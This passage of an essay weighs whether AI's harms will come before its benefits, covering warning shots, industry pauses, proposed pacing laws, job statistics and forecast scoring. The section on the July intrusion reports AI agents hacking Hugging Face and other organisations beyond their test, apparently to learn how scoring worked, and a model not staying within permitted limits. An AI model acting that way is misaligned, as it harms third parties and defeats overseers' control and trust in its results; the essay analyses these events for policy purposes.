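Barak finds Sable less realistic than stories in which a chain of increasingly capable systems gradually becomes untrustworthy. He asks readers to imagine that the transition has gone very badly by 2030, or perhaps by 2035 or 2040, and to work out how it happened. His possible explanations include loss of control, catastrophic misuse, a small group seizing power, and authoritarian countries gaining the upper hand over democracies. He thinks a bad transition would most likely be a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine.

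In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most profitable clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government stops the general release of new models, leaving the best systems available only to AI companies and the national security agencies. China begins a secret programme of its own. In the end one country believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. Barak compares this to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of its participants intended.

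He doesn't offer the story as a forecast, and he expects the coming years to turn out very well for humanity. Not all the harm in the story would be permanent, either. Countries have recovered from unemployment, terrorism and even world wars, so most of the story could happen and things could still get better afterwards. The harm from a nuclear first strike might be permanent.

During a bad period, people's ability to correct what has gone wrong is a better guide to whether it will end than their unhappiness alone. Barak thinks a permanent underclass could not last in a working democracy, because suffering voters would force the government to act. But he also worries that AI could weaken democracy itself, since AI officials would not resign or leak documents if a government told them to go after its opponents. Recovery would remain possible if governments still lost elections and gave up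 power during the bad years, but worse throughout would become much more likely if they stopped doing so.

### Gains that stay ahead of the losses

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) makes the best-known case for steady improvement. The "singularity" usually means a point at which machine intelligence transforms the world faster than people can follow. Altman thinks the process has already begun and is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". According to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he expects gradual changes that look enormous only in hindsight. He accepts that jobs will disappear, but thinks that what people can do and buy will grow quickly enough to make up for it.

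Gradual change or slow adoption would soften job losses. But Kulveit and colleagues fear gradual change because people may not notice that they are losing influence in small steps. The good results so far are equally weak support for expecting AI to keep doing good, since we would also see them if AI did good first and harm later.

Critics have attacked the essay's tone as well as its reasoning. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says the essay's central thesis seems to be that AI is "all upside". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman and Amodei both run companies that sell AI, so Altman's optimism is no more independent than Amodei's warnings.

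Things could also get better throughout if well-aligned AI made a country rich fast enough for the government to compensate people for their losses before those losses did much damage. Barak points out that any massive economic effect of AI would come with a massive increase in growth, which could both pay for a larger safety net and reduce government deficits.

To see how much growth helps, suppose an economy produces 100 a year and workers earn 66 of it. Their pay then falls to 36% of its old level, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, so they lose about 42 a year. The table shows the share of national output that the government would have to transfer to workers to restore their old income.

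| Time since wages fell | If output grows 2% a year | If output grows 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| 5 years | 38% | 18% |
| 10 years | 35% | 8% |

Fast growth makes the remedy affordable within a few years, but in the first year the transfer would have to be as large as in the slow economy. To avoid a bad period altogether, a government would have to have the payments ready before wages fell and be willing to make them. Growth doesn't solve Sterri's paradox, which is about this willingness.

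The faster version of "better throughout" also relies heavily on the assumption that the AI is well aligned, and fast arrival would give people less time to test this. An AI that arranged generous payments in its first month could be sincere, or it could be behaving well only until it was powerful.

"Better throughout" is still the easiest of the rival orders to refute. A bad period of the kind in the sample forecast would refute it, but a few bad months in one industry would not.

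### Several orders at once

In each argument so far, everyone in the world, or at least in a country, goes through the same sequence. Korinek and Suh drop that assumption in one version of their model, where some workers have skills that machines take longer to match. A shrinking group of "superstar" workers then earns more and more, and their lives get better throughout, while everyone else's wages collapse because automation destroys most of the value of their labour.

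The order for a whole population can then depend on the size of each group. In the following example, everyone starts with the same income, and the figures show how far each group is above or below the no-AI path. Office workers lose their jobs first and later find better ones. Manual workers do well until robots improve. Investors gain throughout.

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | −20% | −10% | +15% |
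| Manual workers | +10% | +5% | −20% |
| Investors | +5% | +15% | +30% |
| Average, if the groups are equal in size | −2% | +3% | +8% |
| Average, if 60% are manual workers and 20% are in each other group | +3% | +4% | −3% |

If the groups are the same size, the average gets worse and then better, although two thirds of the people never go through that sequence. If there are more manual workers, the average gets better and then worse, even though AI's effect on each group is unchanged.

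Countries may also differ. Jedlička expects AI to spread at several speeds because institutions vary. He suggests that the European Union's worker protections and social insurance may help it absorb job losses, whereas the United States relies more on voluntary rules. The evidence on jobs already varies by place. Ruan cites one study that linked exposure to AI in Europe with employment growth, mainly in higher-skilled occupations, and another that found AI adoption reduced employment in local labour markets in the United States. The European study covers the years before generative AI and measures which jobs AI could affect, while the American one measures actual adoption, so the contrast doesn't prove that European institutions made the difference.

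The order can also differ between areas of life. New medicines might help patients immediately, as vaccines did, while hospitals suffer more cyberattacks. Software security could then improve while the danger from engineered diseases is still growing. In the same decade, one person could benefit from the medicines, lose her job and have less say in how her country is run. Judging whether that decade was better or worse for her requires weighing health, work and political influence against one another.

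The order of harm and good could differ between groups, countries and areas of life for decades, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would give all of them the same ending.

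## Judge whether early harm brings better safeguards

In some versions of the worse-before-better claim, the bad period causes the recovery. On this view, governments and companies take a danger seriously only after it has hurt someone, so early damage leads to the safeguards that make later years better. People who study AI risk call a harmful but survivable event of this kind a warning shot.

The argument depends on four conditions. People must be able to see the harm. They must be able to trace it to AI, rather than to a careless employee or a weak economy. Enough people and institutions must survive to respond. Finally, a remedy must exist, and someone must have the power to impose it on unwilling companies or countries.

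Many of the harms in the earlier arguments fail at least one condition. Nobody could respond to extinction. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might be too gradual to notice. Job losses are easy to see, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm cut staff because it lost customers, borrowed too much or bought an AI system.

A warning shot is also evidence that the danger is real. Suppose people think AI is equally likely to carry a 30% or a 2% chance of catastrophe, which averages 16%. Then an incident happens that is four times as likely if the higher figure is correct. They should now be 80% confident in the higher figure, which raises the average to about 24%. Reforms would have to remove about a third of the danger just to bring the average back to 16%. So even if an incident leads to real reforms, the world may be no safer than people believed it was before.

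### Two earlier warnings

Thalidomide is the standard example of harm that led to regulation. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Worldwide, it injured roughly 10,000 children in the womb, and many were born with severely shortened limbs. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany in late 1961.

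The United States largely escaped, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept refusing to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. Her story reached the newspapers in July 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his bill seemed unlikely to pass. Congress passed a version of it within three months. The new law required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it, and generally required researchers to get the consent of people in drug trials.

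All four conditions held. Photographs showed the injuries, doctors traced them to one product, and the FDA already had some power to keep drugs off the market. But Kefauver had started work on the reform before the scandal, so the harm mostly sped it up. The reform also didn't fully fit the danger. Requiring proof that a drug worked would not have protected anyone from thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. A warning shot may bring in whatever measure is ready, even if it doesn't suit the problem.

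The American response to competition from Chinese imports was much weaker. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, a November 2026 opinion article, notes that trade with China lowered prices and created service jobs overall, but hurt places that depended on manufacturing. Imports grew quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the best-known studies of their effects appeared about a decade after that. Economists have attributed about two million lost American jobs to these imports. A federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports had existed since 1962, but it reached few of the people affected, and Congress let it close to new applicants in 2022. The United States imposed large tariffs only in 2018, long after the worst losses.

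Gradual job losses from AI would look more like this than like thalidomide. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes one proposed remedy for the problem of attribution, a bill by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley that would make major companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. They introduced it in 2025, and it had stalled by October 2026.

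Thalidomide and the China trade are both famous for how they ended, so they show how a warning can work or fail but are weak evidence of how often either happens.

### From the July intrusion to the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had asked them to attack it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident.

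OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of a similar kind on hold until 28 August.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and the July intrusion had shown what a large group of agents might do. The intrusion hurt no one and caused little economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

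He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out attacks to any serious degree, so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous systems. He now wanted more time because current models do show such behaviour, which researchers can study. If slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" and they used it for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk.

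Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators inside the company the same kind of access employees have. Then companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Finally, those governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states, though he expects such an agreement to be hard to verify. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

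Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In late September, after further incidents involving its agents, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests.

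On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for exchanging information with China about AI incidents.

### What had changed by December

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose tasks include planning responses to threats from very advanced AI. That month, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress also became public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that under the draft only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would need to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people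 killed or seriously injured.

Amodei asked for more on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. After training a significantly stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable.

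Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a second measure from the essay. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft.

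The training delay only partly supports the warning-shot argument. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But his September essay cited the July intrusion as a reason to slow down, so the intrusion may have influenced the delay indirectly.

The responses differ greatly in how firmly they bind anyone:

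| Response | What kind it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Promise, partly carried out | Companies control what the evaluators see |
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | Action | OpenAI decided when to resume in August, and decides again now |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Action, by its own account | Nobody outside can check the original date |
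| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Promise | Anthropic decides which research counts |
| White House accord | Promise | No legal force |
| US–China incident channel | Agreement between governments | Sharing information doesn't slow anyone down |
| 60 to 90 days' wait | Proposed law | No bill or sponsor named in the essay |
| Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois | Binding rules | They require disclosure, and predate the July intrusion |

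The first promise has already weakened in practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but says evaluators aren't getting the full employee-like access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

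Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay to investors in October as a business risk. The company could face legal trouble for making a false statement to investors, so the delay was probably real, although the dates and the standard for ending it are Anthropic's own.

The July intrusion met three of the four conditions well. Hugging Face disclosed it within days, OpenAI soon identified its own agents as the likely attackers, and nobody was hurt. It didn't meet the fourth, because nobody could impose a remedy on every company. After thalidomide, the FDA could enforce the new rules as soon as Congress passed them. Each AI company could pause its own work but had no authority over its rivals, and the president, who might have sought that authority, didn't want to slow the companies down.

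This could change. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and describes growing calls for restrictions. Five months is a short time for Congress, although the 1962 law passed less than three months after Kelsey's story broke. The evidence so far suggests that a near miss can quickly change what companies do, but it has not yet produced binding limits.

Amodei's own record is also a reason to doubt that harm has to come first. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had already called for binding rules, including a government power to block dangerous models. He decided the time had come mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. A convincing demonstration may therefore be enough of a warning to bring about better safeguards before anything goes badly wrong.

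### How much time the new measures buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effects with the group's model of AI development. Lifland looks at two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to the first milestone | Delay to the second |
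|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days' wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Lifland reports separately that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the forecasting model, which he thinks is slightly too low.

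Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", since leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei measures the delay against his rivals' position and Lifland measures it against the arrival of dangerous AI. Anthropic could give up much of its lead and barely slow AI development worldwide, because its own research and everyone else's would continue during the delay.

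Neither wait comes close to the year or two that Amodei wanted. On Lifland's estimates, the longer one postpones the second milestone by at most five months, or about 40% of a year, and the 14-day wait postpones it by about 8% of a year. Other parts of Amodei's proposed law, including a power to block models that become too capable without better safeguards, might add more time, but nobody can calculate how much until someone specifies the thresholds.

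The mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a more generous figure and is much angrier about it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. If nothing at all happened during each 14-day wait, the gain would be

6 × 14 = 84 days

He considers both assumptions optimistic. In September he compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to about 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure for Amodei's offer, and that the driver should stop the car.

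Lifland and Häggström disagree with Amodei about more than the number of days. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be built safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries hard to negotiate a deal with China. If China refuses, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

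Häggström argues that Anthropic should stop unconditionally, even if nobody else does, because a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. But if its rivals are only a few months behind, stopping may delay the outcome by only a few months. A stop by a leading company might persuade governments to act, which would delay it far longer, but that depends on politics and can't be calculated from the gap between companies.

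The most important disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but too small if alignment needs a year or two of concentrated work, and it barely changes the odds if alignment needs ten years. What developers do with the time also matters. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could matter as much as the delay, but an estimate of the delay in days doesn't include it.

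thezvi asks Amodei a useful question: would he support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it? If he would, his objection is about enforcement, and a reliable treaty would answer it. If he wouldn't, China is not his main reason.

### Paying for the transition before it starts

Economic harm is easier to prepare for than a catastrophe, because governments already know how to replace part of people's lost income. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* is one of several recent proposals to protect workers from disruption by AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 report, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify waiting.

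One common element is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. Suppose a worker's pay falls from $60,000 a year to $45,000, and the insurance covers half the difference for two years. That costs $7,500 a year, or $15,000 in all. AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis in which AI eliminates as many as 25 million American jobs in five years. If everyone who lost one of those jobs made the same claim, the insurance would cost $375 billion.

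Proposals with published costs range from very small to enormous:

| Measure | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE US, a non-profit that will test retraining and job incentives | Over $500 million | Launched with this funding, starting in four states |
| A plan by Gene Sperling and Jacob Leibenluft | $46 billion | Proposal |
| $1,000 a month for every American | $3.7 trillion a year | Proposal |

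Free Beacon's *Democrats Eye $46 Billion Welfare Spending Blowout to Combat AI 'Dislocation'* gives a hostile but detailed account of the second plan, whose authors both served in Democratic administrations. The plan would spend $20 billion on firms that avoid layoffs, for example by reassigning workers or shortening their week without cutting their pay. States would get $15 billion for career support and training, and the Department of Labor would get $10 billion for innovation grants. The remaining $1 billion would pay for better labour statistics. If AI did eliminate 25 million jobs, $46 billion would be $1,840 per job, so the plan fits a moderate disruption much better than a huge one.

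Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Semafor's *Debatable*, puts the cost of a basic income at half the federal budget. He considers it premature to plan for mass unemployment that nobody has seen yet.

An alternative is to pass laws that tie the size of the response to what happens. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would raise the limit on unemployment benefits from 26 weeks to 52 if unemployment reached 8.5%, according to CBS News. Marinescu, in *Resilient by Design*, proposes two tiers. If AI causes only brief unemployment, displaced workers would get longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness becomes large and persistent, the emphasis would move to a guaranteed income. This approach suits uncertain forecasts well because nobody has to decide in 2026 what will happen.

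Critics have two main objections. Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, say that earlier programmes did little for workers in transition and raised costs for everyone else. The record of aid to workers hurt by imports partly supports them. Free Beacon repeats the textbook argument that people look less hard for work while they receive benefits. Marinescu replies that research generally finds this effect to be limited, and that it matters less when jobs are scarce.

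Sterri's paradox makes waiting for a crisis especially risky here. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險* (2026), summarizing a New York Times report, says that Washington usually moves slowly except in an emergency, and that most of the bills on AI and jobs have stalled. But by the time an emergency comes, workers may have lost the bargaining power they would need to get a good settlement. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) tries to address both problems by having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would give workers a reason to join a union before they needed its political strength.

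Companies face a similar problem. In its policy framework for job displacement, Anthropic says it would support government rules on the pace of displacement if jobs were being lost faster than the economy could absorb. It wants the rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Amodei writes in his June essay that he warns about job losses so that governments and companies can prepare. If they believe him and prepare well, the losses may never come, and his forecast will look wrong because people acted on it. This is called a self-defeating forecast.

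Suppose a harm has a 60% chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 10% chance if they act. Suppose also that a more alarming forecast is more likely to persuade them, so that the chance of action equals the published probability, p. The true chance of harm is then

60% × (1 − p) + 10% × p

| Published forecast | Chance that governments act | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
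| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% |

Only a forecast of 40% turns out to be accurate. If a forecaster works out that the danger of doing nothing is 60% and publishes that number, the danger falls to 30%. In some cases no published forecast can be accurate. If governments act only when the forecast exceeds 50%, and acting lowers the danger from 60% to 10%, every forecast above 50% is too high and every other forecast is too low.

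Warnings can also make harm more likely. A president who hears that AI will soon be powerful enough to threaten the world may conclude that his country has to build it first. An employer who reads that AI will replace junior staff may stop hiring them before AI can do their work.

Amodei objects to treating AI risk like a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on what people choose to do. He is right, but this makes his warnings harder to test. He feared that a group of agents could take over the internet between March and September 2027, assuming they were as badly aligned as those of July. If they haven't done so by then, companies may have fixed the alignment problem in time, or he may have overestimated the danger.

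A forecaster can reduce the problem by publishing two probabilities of harm, one if governments take a named precaution and one if they don't. She should also state how likely they are to take it. Observers can then score the forecast that matches what governments did. Anyone who claims that a warning worked should give evidence that people prepared. For example, large AI job losses had not appeared by October 2026, but most bills meant to prevent or soften them had stalled, so government action is a poor explanation for their absence.

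Even with good records, years without harm after a precaution are weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger in the table is real. If governments do nothing and no harm follows, she should lower that chance to 29%. If they take the precaution and no harm follows, she should lower it only to 47%, because she expected no harm whether or not the danger was real.

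She would learn more by comparing places that prepared with places that didn't. RAISE US is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, so researchers could check whether displaced workers find jobs with similar pay faster there than in neighbouring states. The comparison would be imperfect, because states that volunteer for such a programme may already be better at helping people back to work.

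## Compare dated predictions with the record

Few worse-before-better predictions have both a deadline and a measure. The table shows how the main ones stood in early December 2026. It also includes two forecasts of little harm, because they should be tested the same way.

| Prediction | Deadline | Measure | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gawdat (2025): signs of dystopia escalate in 2026 | End of 2026 | None | Impossible to score |
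| Gawdat (2025): "a clear slip" in 2027 | End of 2027 | None | Not yet due |
| Gawdat (2026): 30% of jobs gone by 2027 | Start or end of 2027 | Number of jobs | No sign of it in US figures |
| Amodei (2025): AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Spring 2026 to spring 2030 | Employment in those jobs | Down about 11% since 2022, on the nearest measure |
| Amodei (2025): unemployment could reach 10 to 20% | Spring 2026 to spring 2030 | Unemployment rate | 4.0% in the US |
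| Goldman Sachs (2025): about half a point more unemployment while workers adjust | Mid-2030s | Unemployment rate | Half a point lower than a year earlier |
| Acemoglu (2024): AI ready to take over or heavily assist with about 5% of jobs | 2034 | Share of jobs | Not yet due |

2026 is almost over, but Gawdat's prediction for the year can't be checked. Gizmodo reports that he expected AI to disrupt freedom, human connection, accountability, reality and power, but he gave no measure for any of them. His "clear slip" has the same problem. He could still fix that before 2027 begins by choosing a measure, such as an index of press freedom, and stating how far it would have to fall for the prediction to count as true.

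His newer prediction about jobs can be measured. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, a Reuters report, gives 7.7 million job openings in October, or 1.09 for every unemployed person. That implies about 7.1 million unemployed people in a workforce of about 173 million, with 166 million employed. Thirty per cent of those jobs is 50 million. Even if Gawdat meant the end of 2027, American employers would have to cut nearly four million jobs a month from now on, compared with the 6,000 they cut in November.

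Amodei's forecast, which Transformer dates to spring 2025, is harder to judge because he said only what AI could do within one to five years and gave no probability. A miss in 2030 would count heavily against him if he had meant 80%, but hardly at all if he had meant 20%.

Unemployment is far below his range. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), and reaching even 10% would mean about ten million more people out of work. But the forecast runs until 2030, so it hasn't failed.

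The nearest measure for the other half of Amodei's forecast comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, or roughly 3% a year. At that pace, the total fall would reach about 22% by mid-2030. To reach 50% by then, employment would have to fall by 13% a year after June 2026, about four times as fast. This comparison favors Amodei because it counts losses from before he made the forecast, but young people in exposed occupations are only a rough stand-in for entry-level office jobs.

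The calmer forecasts haven't come true yet either. Goldman Sachs expected a small rise in unemployment, but the rate has fallen, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Jobs since 2022

The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. If four people out of a workforce of 100 are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate drops from 4% to 3% (3 out of 99) although nobody has found a job. Something similar happened in the United States in November, when 178,000 people left the workforce. Immigration has fallen and many older Americans are retiring, so the country needs far fewer new jobs to keep the rate steady. The Straits Times puts the number between zero and 40,000 a month, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024.

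Other figures also suggest that the labour market is quiet rather than collapsing, and none of them looks like a sign of a bad period for the country as a whole. New claims for unemployment benefits have dropped to their lowest level in more than 57 years. Employers have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 9,700 in 2025 and 166,000 in 2023 and 2024. The Los Angeles Times attributes increased hiring in factories and construction to investment in AI.

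Young people are doing worse, and the payroll study is the best evidence that AI may be part of the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021, with data on 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, divided them into five groups, and compared young workers in the top two groups with those in the other three.

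| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the more exposed occupations | 100 | 89 |
| In the less exposed occupations | 100 | 110 |

If the first group had kept pace with the second, it would also stand at 110. It stands at 89, which is 19% lower. The 19% figure appears in headlines and is easy to misread as a loss of 19% of jobs. Nearly half of the shortfall is due to growth in the less exposed occupations.

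Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their work. Base pay has hardly responded.

Firms reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer, with no comparable rise in departures. This harm is hard to see because people who are never hired don't receive redundancy notices. A bill in Congress would make companies report AI-related layoffs, but the reports would leave out most of this harm.

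The study doesn't prove that AI is the cause. In a summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) give several reasons for caution. The shortfall shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires. Some of the divergence began before people had tools like ChatGPT. The divergence is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys.

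Studies of other groups find gains and losses at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. But writers' monthly earnings on one online freelance platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study of freelance work found that demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

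*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds a similar mix of harm and benefit within the occupations more exposed to AI. Unemployment among graduates rose by about half a percentage point, but their real hourly pay rose by about 2.6%. Pay rose by about 3% for workers aged 30 to 49, so AI's early years may have been good for them, but workers under 30 had no detectable gain.

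### AI or remote work?

Firms also began hiring fewer juniors around the time office workers started working from home. Remote work could plausibly cause this, because beginners are harder to supervise when managers rarely see them, and they learn more slowly away from their colleagues.

The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because they fall on the same people. Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, and electricians rank near the bottom for both. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two lists of occupations, where 1 would mean an identical order. In a study that looks only at AI exposure, an effect of remote work can therefore look like an effect of AI.

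They tested this with data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, dating from 2017 to 2025. When they looked at remote work and AI separately, a large difference in exposure to either one went with a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When they put both into the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire relatively fewer juniors.

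The timing somewhat supports this explanation. In OPB's public radio report *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their result holds when they account for remote work. Remote work also doesn't easily explain why the losses are concentrated where AI automates tasks, or why the shortfall kept growing, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

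Both sides could be right, since Lambert and Schindler measure the share of hires who are juniors and have no data after 2025, while the payroll study counts young people in work up to mid-2026. Remote work may have started the decline and AI may now be adding to it. Firms that bring their staff back to the office offer a good test. If remote work is the main cause, those firms should start hiring juniors again even as they use more AI.

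Another approach is to survey the people who make the decisions, as Rost and Stephany (2026) did in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* In mid-2026, they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra staff, and randomly varied whether the work was routine or required judgement. Managers were less willing to use AI in place of a junior employee when the work required judgement, by about half a point on a five-point scale. This suggests that juniors are vulnerable because of the tasks firms give them, and might be safer with different ones.

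The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of juniors. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced workers to supervise AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of them too. The managers may misjudge both their future needs and how AI will affect them, but anyone can compare their expectations with actual hiring in 2028.

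The figures on graduate unemployment are less alarming. In a 2026 study that Rost and Stephany cite, Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to other people. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports a rate of 5.6% for recent graduates in the second quarter of 2026. But 42% were underemployed, which generally means working in a job that doesn't need a degree. The unemployment rate can stay stable while graduates' jobs get worse, because someone who wanted to be an analyst and now serves coffee counts as employed.

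The outlook for graduates also changed quickly. In autumn, the median employer planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring the median employer planned to hire 5.6% more.

### Benefits over the same years

Evidence of harm can't show by itself that the harm came first, because the benefits might have come earlier or at the same time. Benefits are harder to find in the statistics, partly because a new ability can take years to improve anyone's life.

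In a study that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At those rates, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. The extra work might be an investment that brings benefits later, as in the productivity J-curve, or it might be code that nobody needs. Checking how many people use the new software in 2028 would help to show which.

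One of the best-tested AI results in science is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a blind test in 2020, the organisers compared its predictions with unpublished laboratory results, and many of the predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. Biologists could use the predictions at once, but patients benefit only if the work leads to new treatments, which usually take a decade or more to develop and test.

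A result closer to patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers than those who followed the usual procedure, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, the evidence that AI caused these differences is much stronger than in any of the job studies. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent deaths, and some of the additional cancers might never have made anyone ill.

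| Area | Harm | Benefit | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Young people in exposed occupations are 19% behind their peers | Higher pay for graduates and mid-career workers in such occupations | Disputed for both |
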